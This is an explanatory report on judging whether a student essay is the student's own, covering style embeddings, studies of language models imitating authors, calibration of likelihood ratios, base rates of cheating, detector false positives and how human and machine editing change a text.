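The explanation is less certain for LUAR and STAR, but it would fit Zeng and Nini's suggestion that these networks react partly to machine style in general. Such a reaction could also harm an honest writer. If Ines ran her own essay through a tool that replaces repeated words with synonyms, its wording would become more varied, and a network that reacts to variety might reject the essay even though its argument and sentences are hers.

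Some researchers have used this sensitivity deliberately. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024) describes detectors that treat a language model as one more author and use style embeddings to recognise its writing from a few examples, whereas ordinary detectors learn from hundreds or thousands. Combining several short documents into one longer sample gave the best results. A teacher could in principle use the same approach to see whether an essay is closer to Ines's earlier writing or to a chatbot's answers to the same question. This would compare two possible authors, but it would not test whether her cousin wrote the essay.

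Gupta and Ishihara's reviews show that chatbots have recognisable styles. A classifier that used LUAR's embeddings to sort the reviews into seven groups, one for humans and one for each model, was right 86.5% of the time. Classifiers that only counted words did equally well. All three classifiers identified more than 95% of the human reviews correctly, but they often mistook Gemini's reviews for human ones. Some of this success may have nothing to do with style. The list of the most useful words contains "don't", "I've" and several other contractions twice each, presumably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one. The software often determines which apostrophe appears, so a student could change this feature just by typing in a different program.

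However, other tools can detect machine text better than style embeddings. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 ways of turning text into numbers on a range of tasks. On ordinary machine-text detection, the highest score was 36 out of 100, by DeBERTa, a general-purpose language model not trained to recognise authors. The embedding StyleDistance scored 30, LUAR about 28 and STAR 23. These scores are not percentages of texts caught, so only their order matters here. DeBERTa did well because part of its original training was to spot words that another language model had swapped into a sentence. On machine text altered to escape detection, STAR and DeBERTa both scored 100, but the embedding MSR scored 0.1. A school can therefore infer little about one embedding from a good result for another.

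Rivera Soto and colleagues also measured how much embeddings depend on topic when used to compare authors. STAR's AUC was 0.88 on passages whose subject could reveal the author and 0.58 on passages with no shared content, where the best AUC for any embedding was 0.66. Asking a chatbot to compare the texts may be no better. In a small test of finding another text by the same author, LUAR ranked a correct one first 83% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 59% of the time.

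### Imitations that passed

Two papers from 2025 report far more successful imitations. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 400 writers of news articles, Enron emails, forum posts and blogs. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, then wrote its own version of that text. The researchers used neural networks trained for authorship verification to test whether the model's version and the original had the same author. For comparison, four of the models also did the task with only the summary.

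| Accepted as the author's | With five samples | With the summary only |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

In the second column, the models had only a summary and no samples of the author's style, yet the networks accepted more than 90% of their news articles. This weakens the results in the first column. Each generated article covered the same events as the real one, so the networks were probably responding to the shared topic. For emails, the samples raised acceptance by about 11 percentage points, which is a better guide to how much imitating the author's style helped. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

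The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Zeng and Nini both used Enron emails and included GPT-4o, but their results were almost opposite. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write up the content of the author's own email, and their networks compared the result with that email. Zeng and Nini had it rewrite a stranger's text. They add that Wang and colleagues relied on specially built networks instead of established forensic methods. A student's essay falls somewhere between the two cases, because it may share a subject with her earlier essays, but the teacher is unlikely to have a version of the same essay that she certainly wrote.

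Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, used student-style essays to test how well five freely downloadable models could imitate an author from different amounts of material. The researchers' program accepted 3–7% of the imitations as the author's own when the models had only a statistical summary of the author's style, 68–95% when they had one paragraph by the author, and 91–100% when they had two. When the models continued an essay from its first half, the program accepted 97–100%.

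These figures would be alarming for a school if the program measured only style, but it may have accepted the continuations because they stayed on topic. Jemama and Kumar built it from pairs of 500-word passages, and each "same author" pair was the beginning and end of a single essay, so the two passages shared a subject as well as an author. The program also used an embedding designed to capture meaning. Staying on topic explains the single-paragraph results less well, because the models were told to choose a different subject, but Jemama and Kumar report no check on how different the subjects were. On a second set of more conversational essays, the program rejected 27% of the genuine pairs.

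The same imitations could still be recognised as machine text by their perplexity, a measure of how well a language model can predict a text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model would have to choose between at each step. The human essays averaged 29.5 and the machine ones about 16. A detector with a threshold of 20 would have caught about 90% of the machine texts but also flagged up to 15% of the human essays, which is too many to justify accusing anyone. Even so, a text that passes a comparison with the author's earlier writing can fail a general test for machine text.

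Machine text can be more varied than human writing and still easier to predict, because entropy and perplexity measure different things. Entropy, as Zeng and Nini calculated it, measures how varied the words are regardless of their order, whereas perplexity measures how hard each word is to predict from the words before it. A chatbot can go a whole page without repeating an adjective while choosing the most predictable adjective every time. A person may use "but" eight times in an essay and put it where a language model would give it a low probability.

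Wang and colleagues found a similar split with GPTZero, a commercial detector. It labelled fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's imitations of news articles, forum posts and blogs as human, but 17% of its imitation emails. For Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails, the figure was 54%. Some more determined attacks have fooled authorship software itself. Gupta and Ishihara cite experiments by Alperin and colleagues, in which the software accepted up to 78% of impersonations written with openly available models.

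### Models trained on one author's books

Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen texts, while prompting leaves it unchanged. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than prompting in an experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Graduates of leading American writing programmes and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For 30 of these authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works. Readers saw a human and a machine passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style.

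Readers with writing degrees strongly preferred the human passages to those from prompted models. After the models were fine-tuned, these readers chose the machine's passage about 74% of the time, and general readers chose it about 80% of the time. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the rate for another detector, GPTZero, fell from 91% to zero.

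This is the most worrying result so far for a publisher, because Pangram, which performs so well on ordinary machine text, missed almost all of these passages. The figures are for the 2025 version, and the current one may do better. The experiment also does not show whether a comparison with the author's books would have caught them. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked which of two imitations, one by a machine and one by a talented graduate, was closer to Atwood's writing. A machine's imitation can be the closer of the two and still be easy to tell from Atwood's own work. The passages were also short for stylometry, which usually needs several times as many words.

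Fine-tuning might remove the features that helped LUAR and STAR in Zeng and Nini's test. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that it removed much of the machine's usual style, such as its density of clichés. A method that had rejected imitations partly because they sounded like a machine would then have to rely on the author's habits alone. This is a bigger concern for novelists than for students, because there is more of a novelist's writing to train on. A novelist's collected works can run to a million words or more, while Ines's ten essays contain perhaps ten thousand.

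### How far the results apply to current models

Students in December 2026 have much better models than GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Better chatbots don't change the method's false alarm rate, which the Melbourne study estimated at 17–25% of genuine texts, because these errors come from variation in students' own writing. A school that adopted the method today should expect a similar rate on similar texts, or a higher one if its students' writing varies more.

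The catch rates of 61% and 79% reflect how far one model's default style lay from the writing of a few dozen students. Newer models write differently, and their default style could be closer to the students' writing or further from it. The best evidence on later models comes from Gupta and Ishihara's test, in which GPT 5.2 never passed as the author. This gives no sign that OpenAI's models had become better at imitating ordinary people from a few samples, but the test used product reviews and LUAR, so its figures can't be compared directly with those from Melbourne. Gemini 3 Pro's results also show that models of the same generation can differ widely. All six models tested are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 family.

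Well-known writers are the most likely exception to the pattern of failed imitations, since current models can identify many of them from a single text. Recognising a style is easier than imitating it, but results for anonymous reviewers and email writers are still a poor guide to how well a current model could imitate a famous novelist.

A school can partly test how well the method works by giving a current chatbot the same essay questions that its students answered, comparing the results with the earlier writing of students who have agreed to take part, and counting how many the method rejects. It should also test genuine essays to see how many of those the method rejects. If the method rejected all of 20 machine essays, the true catch rate could still be as low as 86% because the sample is so small. The test would also need repeating whenever students moved to a new model.

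## From a score to the chance that an accusation is false

A school that tests a method on its own students gets two sets of scores, one for genuine essays and one for essays that a chatbot or another student wrote. It still has to decide which scores are suspicious and estimate how likely it is that a student with a suspicious score wrote the essay. That chance depends partly on how many students cheat, so a method that looks accurate in a published test can still produce mostly false accusations in a class where few students cheat.

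### Setting the threshold

Suppose the school has one trusted essay by each of 200 students. A program scores how similar each essay is to the same student's other work. The school sets the threshold just above the ten lowest scores, so the method flags 5% of these genuine essays. On new genuine essays, the rate could easily be anywhere between 2% and 9%, because ten flagged essays are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The school should check the threshold on other students before using it.

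With only ten earlier essays by Ines, her teacher could not get the false positive rate below 9%. Pooling students can lower it to 5% or even 1%, but this assumes that Ines's writing varies about as much as her schoolmates' does. If her ten essays differ widely from one another, the method will flag her genuine work more often than the average rate.

Using a program's scores without checking the threshold is much riskier. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reproduces figures from RAID, a large benchmark for AI detectors. With the threshold at 0.5, the obvious choice on a scale from 0 to 1, a detector called GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts as machine-written, while another, Binoculars, flagged none. Raising GLTR's threshold to 0.95 reduced the share of human texts it flagged to 0.05%.

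Li and Wan therefore set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of human texts. They found that nearly every detector's accuracy varied with how well the writers knew English, so a detector may flag more than 5% of the human texts from some groups. But the accuracy figures combine human and machine texts, so they don't show which learners a detector would falsely accuse most often.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

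A threshold treats an essay that barely fails the same as one that fails badly, whereas a likelihood ratio distinguishes the two. Here, the ratio is how many times more probable a score is if somebody else wrote the essay than if the student did. The next table uses invented figures that roughly match the Danish network, which flags an essay if its similarity to the student's earlier work is below 0.57.

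| Similarity | Share of genuine essays | Share of other people's essays | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1% | 40% | 40 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 4% | 32% | 8 |
| 0.4 to 0.57 | 10% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 0.57 or more | 85% | 10% | 0.12 |

The method flags every essay in the top three rows, but a similarity of 0.5 is hardly evidence at all, while one of 0.1 is fairly strong evidence that somebody else wrote the essay. The ratio of 40 is the least reliable figure in the table, because in a test with 100 genuine essays it would depend on just one of them.

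Analysts therefore usually fit a smooth curve to all the scores instead of counting them in bands. This step is known as calibration, and the standard tool for it is logistic regression. With one score per essay, the formula is

ln(likelihood ratio) = a + b × score.

Values of 4.5 for a and −8 for b fit the table well. A similarity of 0.1 then gives a ratio of about 40, and a similarity of 0.5 gives about 1.6.

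Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) compare calibration to weather forecasting in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a well-calibrated ratio of 10 should occur ten times as often for other people's essays as for genuine ones.

Raw scores can be far from this. LambdaG, the method that compares grammar models, produces a total in the form of the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and many of its totals lie between 50 and 100. Read as a natural logarithm, 50 would mean a ratio of more than a billion trillion, yet the method wrongly rejects a quarter of genuine pairs of academic papers. Barlow and colleagues suspect that repetition is the cause. LambdaG adds up the evidence from each word as if it were independent, so a habit counts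 again every time it recurs, although its tenth appearance adds little to the first. An impersonator could exploit this by overdoing a habit. Jamie Starbuck, who wrote emails in his murdered wife's name, used semicolons even more often than she had.

Barlow and colleagues propose two simple corrections. One divides the total by the square root of the number of tokens in the questioned text. The other multiplies it by the share of tokens that occur only once, counted after masking the topic words. For a 900-token essay with a total of −45 and 36 tokens that occur once, the results are −1.5 and −1.8. Neither correction needs a separate set of calibration texts. They measured the quality of the resulting ratios with a cost, which for the ratio used here is

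cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + LR) over genuine texts + average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over other people's texts].

A method that always gives a ratio of 1 has a cost of 1, and a cost above 1 means that the ratios are misleading. Confident mistakes have a high cost, such as 6.7 for a ratio of 100 given to a genuine text. Across fifteen collections of English texts, the correction based on words that occur once matched or beat logistic regression in about 45% of tests. Barlow and colleagues admit they don't fully understand why this correction works so well.

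Two of their results matter for schools. With logistic regression, LambdaG's cost was 0.22 on chat logs but 0.89 on academic papers, so the ratios for academic prose carried little information. With only 40 or 60 calibration cases, logistic regression sometimes raised the cost above 1, and many schools would struggle to collect more cases.

The calibration texts should also resemble the case in genre, length and conditions. To build the different-author pairs, the analyst can pair either the questioned essay with other students' earlier writing, or Ines's earlier writing with other students' essays. The two designs can give systematically different ratios, and there is little research on which is better for texts.

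### How common cheating is

In the test by Stavngaard and colleagues, half of the essays were written by students other than the named author, a far larger share than in a real school. The method caught 89.6% of these essays, and 14.1% of its accusations were false. Because the two halves were equal in size, the false positive rate f satisfies f ÷ (f + 0.896) = 0.141, so f is 0.147.

Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 essays are not the student's own. The system would catch about 45 of them (0.896 × 50) and flag about 140 of the 950 genuine ones (0.147 × 950). Of these 185 accusations, 140 (76%) would be false. The stricter setting would catch 41 essays and flag 93 genuine ones, so 69% of its accusations would be false. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

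| Essays not by the student | False accusation share | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 92% |
| 5% | 76% | 69% |
| 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 14% | 11% |

The same result follows from the likelihood ratio. A flag is 0.896 ÷ 0.147 = 6.1 times more probable if somebody else wrote the essay. Before the test, the odds that somebody else wrote it are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The rule for updating them is

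odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio,

which gives 6.1 ÷ 19 = 0.32. Odds of 0.32 to 1 are a probability of 0.32 ÷ 1.32, or 24%, which leaves a 76% chance that the student wrote the essay.

All these figures concern essays by other Danish students, not machine text. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is the Melbourne study. Its method rejected 79% of GPT-4's reports and an estimated 24% of genuine ones. If a chatbot had written 50 of 1,000 reports, about 85% of the method's accusations would be false.

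The false positive rate, which is the share of honest essays that a detector flags, is easily confused with the chance that a flagged essay is honest. In the Danish example, the first is 14.7% and the second is 76%. Schnell gives an example with a better detector, which catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If a machine wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, the detector would flag 590, of which 495, or 84%, would be human-written. Schnell adds that a result such as "98% AI-generated" may not be a probability. It could be the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a raw score on a percentage scale.

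Even a real probability depends on the assumed base rate. Feature vector difference gave a 17% chance that Ines wrote her eleventh essay, but that figure assumes that half of all essays are somebody else's. If only one in twenty is, the same result means a chance of about 80% that she wrote it.

A teacher who already suspects a student might start from higher odds than 1 to 19. How much higher depends on how reliable the suspicion is. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers to judge 100 application essays, half of which the detector GPTZero had labelled AI-written. When an officer thought an essay was probably AI-written, GPTZero had given it that label 68% of the time. Because half the essays had the label, this corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which would raise a 5% chance to 10%.

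The teacher can't simply multiply that by 6.1 as well. If she became suspicious because the sentences were long and the dashes had disappeared, a program that measures sentence length and dashes will partly count the same evidence again. But if independent evidence, such as a credible witness's account, had already made it as likely as not that Ines bought the essay, a flag would raise the chance to 86%.

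The best threshold also depends on the base rate. In the invented calibration table, the likelihood ratio is about 1 at a similarity of 0.57, so a threshold there gives the fewest errors when half of the essays are somebody else's. When one in twenty is somebody else's, the best threshold is where the ratio is 19, at a similarity of about 0.19. A school that considers a false accusation worse than a missed cheat should set the threshold lower still.

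### Several tests of one writer

Suppose the teacher cuts Ines's eleventh essay into five passages, and the method flags all five. If the method wrongly flagged 14.7% of genuine passages and its mistakes were independent, it would flag all five passages of an honest student's essay only about once in 14,500 cases (0.147⁵). But perhaps Ines wrote long sentences without dashes because a new teacher told her to. That advice would affect all five passages, so the chance of five flags might be close to the chance of one.

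*IA ou pas ?* (Casaux, 2026) raises this objection to an accusation against the novelist Thélyson Orélien. The accuser had raised a detector's error rate to the power of twenty to account for twenty passages from one book.

Agreement between several detectors has the same weakness. In Weixin Liang's 2023 experiment, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 human-written essays as machine-written. If their mistakes had been independent, we would expect all seven to have flagged the same essay in no more than about three cases. According to Schnell, they did so in 18, evidently because the same features of those essays triggered all the detectors.

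An analyst who combines several measurements has to allow for their overlap. In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression to weight each measurement, so that two overlapping ones would not both count in full. They applied this to blog posts by 2,287 people. The best single set of stylistic features, pairs of neighbouring characters, scored 0.47 on the scale that Barlow and colleagues use, where lower is better. Combining all five sets only lowered the score to 0.44, which suggests that they largely measured the same things. Adding two neural networks lowered the best combination's score to 0.32.

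Choosing the passages after seeing their scores can distort the result even more. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written passages, and a critic tests 100 passages from a human-written novel. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 63%. A critic who publishes only the flagged passages makes the novel look far more suspicious than it is. Casaux points out that the accusation against Orélien may have this flaw unless the accuser chose the passages before testing any of them. One safeguard is to select passages by a rule fixed beforehand, such as the first 1,000 words of every chapter, and to publish every score.

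Choosing among detectors creates the same problem. In Liang's experiment, 89 of the 91 genuine essays were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors, so someone who tried all seven could have accused almost every writer. Choosing among students creates the problem too. A teacher who runs the Danish system on a class of 30 honest students should expect it to flag four or five essays, and the lowest score in the class will look striking even though one student has to score lowest.

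### General detectors on texts from before ChatGPT

The best current AI detectors make far fewer false accusations than the Danish system. Isley and colleagues studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. Three of the six yearly rounds came before ChatGPT could have had much effect, so nearly every flag in those rounds should be a mistake. The ranges below cover these three rounds. An applicant counts as flagged if the detector flags at least one of the essays.

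| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Two choices make an honest applicant more likely to be accused. Counting "mixed" labels, given to texts that seem partly human and partly machine-written, multiplies the false accusation rate per essay by five or more. Judging applicants by their worst essay multiplies it again by four or five. Someone using Pangram who made both choices would have accused almost one in eight applicants in 2022, compared with one in 200 for "AI" labels alone.

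The rates were highest in 2022, when the deadline was the day after ChatGPT's release. Isley and colleagues assume that nobody used a language model that year, but earlier models existed, so a few of the flags may be correct.

The mistakes in these figures also cluster on particular people. In 2022, Pangram labelled 2.8% of essays "AI" or "mixed", which makes 14 flags per 100 applicants if each wrote five essays. Those flags fell on 11.9 of those 100 applicants, so about two were repeat flags for the same person. If the mistakes were independent, there would have been fewer than one repeat flag. A second flagged essay is therefore weaker evidence than the first.

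In 2025, GPTZero confidently labelled 29.4% of the essays as AI-written. If its false positive rate was still no higher than 0.3%, at most about 1% of those flags were false. In the school where somebody else wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, a detector with a 0.3% false positive rate would flag about three genuine essays. If a chatbot had written all 50 and the detector caught 45, about 6% of its flags would be false, compared with 76% for the Danish system. If other students had written the 50 essays, the detector would probably miss them all.

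Small differences in how a text is prepared can change the results of even these detectors. When Isley and colleagues removed page headers, essay questions and leftover formatting, 1,015 essays changed label, 865 of them from AI to something else. A teacher who pastes the assignment sheet into a detector along with the essay may cause a false positive.

Published error rates also depend on the texts used to measure them. Casaux notes that Pangram's maker reports a false positive rate of 0.0041% for version 4 on a million English web documents. That is well below the 0.1% rate for version 3.1 on admissions essays in two of the three rounds. Neither rate was measured on French literary novels.

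### The limit on any detector

Better software can't remove every mistake, because people and machines can write the same text. Schnell expresses this limit with total variation, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is half the sum of the differences between them:

total variation = ½ × (|h₁ − m₁| + |h₂ − m₂| + …),

where each h is the chance that a person would write a certain text and each m is the chance that a machine would. If half of the texts are machine-written, the smallest average error that any detector can achieve is

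½ × (1 − total variation).

A detector's error can be zero only if people never write anything that a machine could write. If people and machines produce each text with the same probability, no detector can do better than a coin toss.

To see whether a personal standard changes this, suppose the group is only Ines and Marek, and there are only three kinds of essay.

| | Plain | Polished | Ornate | Smallest possible error |
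|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10% | 50% | 40% | |
| Ines and Marek together | 45% | 45% | 10% | 32.5% |
| Ines | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Marek | 10% | 80% | 10% | 35% |

A detector that doesn't know the author has to compare the machine with the two students together, and it is wrong at least 32.5% of the time. One that knows each student's habits can reduce its average error rate to 25%. In general, as Schnell explains, extra information can't make the best possible detector worse, but here it doesn't help equally with both students. A polished essay in Ines's name is suspicious because she rarely writes them, while Marek usually does, so his earlier writing makes him harder to tell from a machine.

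The limit remains, but it depends on how the machine writes. If someone tells a chatbot to imitate Ines and it writes 70% plain, 20% polished and 10% ornate essays, the smallest possible error for her rises from 15% to 45%. In practice a teacher will do worse than the limit, because the formula assumes that she knows Ines's habits exactly, and she can only estimate them from ten essays. A longer questioned text may help, since it can contain more evidence.

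### How forensic linguists report a result

A linguist testifying in court is supposed to report only the likelihood ratio, not who wrote the text. Ghatpande and colleagues explain that a conclusion about authorship depends on the odds before the test, which the judge or jury must assess from all the evidence. The Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales all support this approach. Much research on authorship software has a different aim. *Self-Calibrating Neural-Probabilistic Model for Authorship Verification Under Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that the PAN tests grade decisions, whereas forensic work needs calibrated ratios.

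A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, so the report has to state both. A rejection by the Melbourne method is about 3.3 times as probable if GPT-4 wrote the text as if the student did, and about 2.9 times as probable if another student wrote it. The ratio between GPT-4 and another student is only 1.1, so the rejection gives almost no reason to suspect one over the other. Mikros recommends treating machine involvement as a separate competing explanation. A careful expert would add the explanation that Ines wrote the essay herself and then used a grammar tool, but giving a ratio for it would require testing texts of that kind.

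Many experts translate the number into words, because few jurors or head teachers have an intuition for likelihood ratios. A 2015 guideline by the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes includes an example scale, on which a ratio between 2 and 10 is "weak support" for one explanation over the other, and a ratio has to exceed 1,000 to count as "strong support". A flag from the Danish system, with a ratio of 6.1, would be weak support.

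The expert also has to show that the method works on texts like those in the case. When American federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence, they consider, among other things, whether the technique has a known error rate. Mikros wants methods validated on the same genre, with error rates for different groups of writers, such as people writing in a second language. For Ines, that means tests on school essays of about 750 words by students her age, since LambdaG's good results on chat logs don't show how well it works on such essays.

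An expert may also report that the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a school did so for every likelihood ratio between 1/10 and 10. In the invented calibration table, only essays with a similarity below 0.2 would then count against a student. If 50 of 1,000 essays were somebody else's, the school would catch 20 of them and wrongly suspect nine or ten honest students, so about a third of its suspicions would still be false. The result would be inconclusive for the other 970 essays.

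## Finding out why a text differs

Suppose Ines's teacher has allowed for gradual change in her style and still finds the eleventh essay unlike the other ten. A school would treat some possible causes as cheating and others as ordinary help. These causes affect a text in different but overlapping ways, so the teacher will usually need evidence from outside the essay as well.

### Seven causes and their signs

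| Cause | What is likely to change | Evidence outside the text |
|---|---|---|
| New genre or assignment | Pronouns, contractions, sentence length; spelling habits stay | Assignment sheet, classmates' essays on the same task |
| Human editor | Errors, punctuation, some word choices; argument stays | Marked-up copy, emails with the editor |
| Translator | Almost all the wording; argument and order stay | The draft in the original language |
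| Ghostwriter | Everything, including the argument | Payments, messages, the ghostwriter's other work |
| Grammar software | Errors disappear; little else changes | The text before correction |
| Machine polishing of a human draft | Longer words, more commas, fewer pronouns; most ideas stay | The human draft, the chatbot log |
| Machine drafting | Everything; vocabulary becomes more varied | The chatbot log, no earlier draft |

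The entries for translators and ghostwriters are reasonable expectations, not experimental results. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on detecting machine text in Russian, notes that researchers have measured how editing changes a text but not how the assignment does. In the studies it reviews, people wrote with no brief, compulsory sections or required length. Ines's teacher can check whether the assignment had an effect by comparing other students' essays on it with their earlier work. If their sentences also became longer, the assignment is a likely cause.

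Translation could easily mislead Marek's tutor. If Marek drafted his essay in Polish and had it translated, the argument would be his, but the translator would have chosen the English function words. The tutor could then compare the Polish draft with the essay Marek once wrote for his Polish Saturday school, even though that essay was useless for judging an English text.

Causes can also combine, as when an editor uses AI to revise an author's text. The American publication of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* was cancelled over suspected machine writing. Ballard denies using AI to write the book but says that an editor used it to revise the self-published edition, according to *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a WIRED report.

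### What human editors change

Park and colleagues had the original and edited versions of 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers. Professional editors had corrected the grammar and improved the wording while keeping the meaning. The median amount of text they added and deleted came to 17.5% of the original's length, but in a sample of 6,000 pairs, the mean word length rose only from 5.20 to 5.25 letters and the mean sentence length fell only from 24.4 to 23.5 words. Larger changes in individual manuscripts may have cancelled out in these averages, so an edited essay may no longer match its author's earlier writing.

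The editing changed the results of some AI detectors, but in opposite directions. The figures below are for manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, so nearly every flag is a mistake.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ rely on word predictability, and correct English is more predictable than English with mistakes. The scores of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell furthest on the most heavily edited manuscripts. The size of these effects is uncertain, since another table in the paper lists Fast-DetectGPT's rise over the same years as 5.4 points instead of 6.4. Still, if an editor worked on Marek's new essay but not on his old ones, the editing could have caused a rise in his Fast-DetectGPT score.

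### What a language model changes

When revising a text, language models usually change much more than a person would. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021 and then revised after an expert's feedback. They gave the first drafts and the same feedback to three models. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56% and used 40–87% more adjectives.

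van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve 300 personal stories. On average, the new versions had 67% more commas, 31% fewer contractions and words that were 8.5% longer. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller, but most still went in the same direction.

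In Ines's essay, by contrast, her dashes disappeared. A model asked to improve her draft would probably have kept them or added more, so their absence is better explained by a strict editor or another writer. But she could also have used a chatbot and removed the dashes herself, because they have become a well-known sign of machine writing. Some people in the study *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) removed them when editing a machine's draft.

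The studies disagree about function words, which many authorship methods rely on. Their share of the text fell by about 8% in van Nuenen's test, but Shan and colleagues found that machine editing raised it, and this was the strongest effect on any of their 14 features. They measured strength by dividing the average change by how much the change varied between texts, so a high value can mean a consistent change rather than a large one. The two studies also used different kinds of text and different models. Function words don't all change in the same direction, either. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns and words such as "the" but used more conjunctions such as "and", so an analyst will learn more from the individual words than from their total.

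### Can software still recognise the author?

In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested whether software could identify a text's author after a language model had rewritten the text to be clearer and more professional. The original texts all predated chatbots. Malik and Awan used two programs, one that counted short letter sequences and words and one that used the style embedding LUAR. The programs had to choose among 50 bloggers, 20 Enron employees or 25 Reuters journalists.

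| | Counts: original | Counts: rewritten | LUAR: original | LUAR: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 81% | 43% | 82% | 15% |
| Emails | 94% | 65% | 71% | 19% |
| News | 91% | 81% | 71% | 70% |

The news articles are an exception because each journalist kept to one subject, which LUAR could still detect after the rewriting. A small model produced these texts, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash caused similar losses for LUAR on the blogs and emails. Most of LUAR's loss remained even with instructions to preserve the author's voice.

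Correcting grammar lowered accuracy much less than rewriting the text. When the model fixed only grammar and spelling, the counting program's accuracy on blogs fell by 5 points, compared with 38.5 points after a full rewrite. An ordinary grammar-correction program lowered LUAR's accuracy by 15 points, compared with 66.5 for the rewrite. A grammar checker therefore probably doesn't explain a very large mismatch, unless it can also rewrite whole sentences, as many now can.

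These results don't give a false positive rate for authorship verification, because a polished blog post may be closer to another blogger's writing than to its author's and still be similar enough to its author's to pass a threshold. Very few studies have directly tested verification on machine-polished drafts. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a related study in which Richburg and colleagues found that people's authorship was harder to recognise in texts written jointly with a model. Letter and word sequences were more stable for verification than embeddings. There seems to be no published error rate for the most common case in a school, where a student writes an essay and then asks a chatbot to improve it. Malik and Awan's results suggest that the rate would be higher than the 15–25% that the Danish and Melbourne methods reached on unpolished work.

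This seems to conflict with Shan and colleagues' finding that edited text stays close to human writing, but they used features that separate people in general from machines. An essay can look human on those features even if it no longer looks like Ines's writing.

### Polishing or drafting

A model supplies much of the final wording in both polishing and drafting. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial detectors could tell polishing from drafting. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite published research abstracts and write new ones from the full articles. The next table shows how many texts the detectors flagged when the original abstracts dated from 2013 to 2015.

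| | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Abstract rewritten by the model | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| New abstract written by the model | 97.4% | 84.3% |

Karr and colleagues describe the flags on rewritten abstracts as a "false-positive risk" for people who use AI honestly, but a machine did produce much of the wording. Its instructions were to improve the prose and make at least some changes, and they did not limit it to grammar. A flag is therefore correct if the question is whether a machine helped to word the abstract, but becomes a mistake when a school takes it to mean that the machine did the author's work. Karr and colleagues recognise this distinction and acknowledge that they did not verify that the edits were limited to grammar, so it is odd that they also call the rewrites "light edits" and treat them as a stand-in for help that the rules allow.

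A text that a machine has only proofread may show little sign of it. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT corrected only typos and grammar in peer reviews of scientific papers. The estimated share of machine-written text in the collection rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

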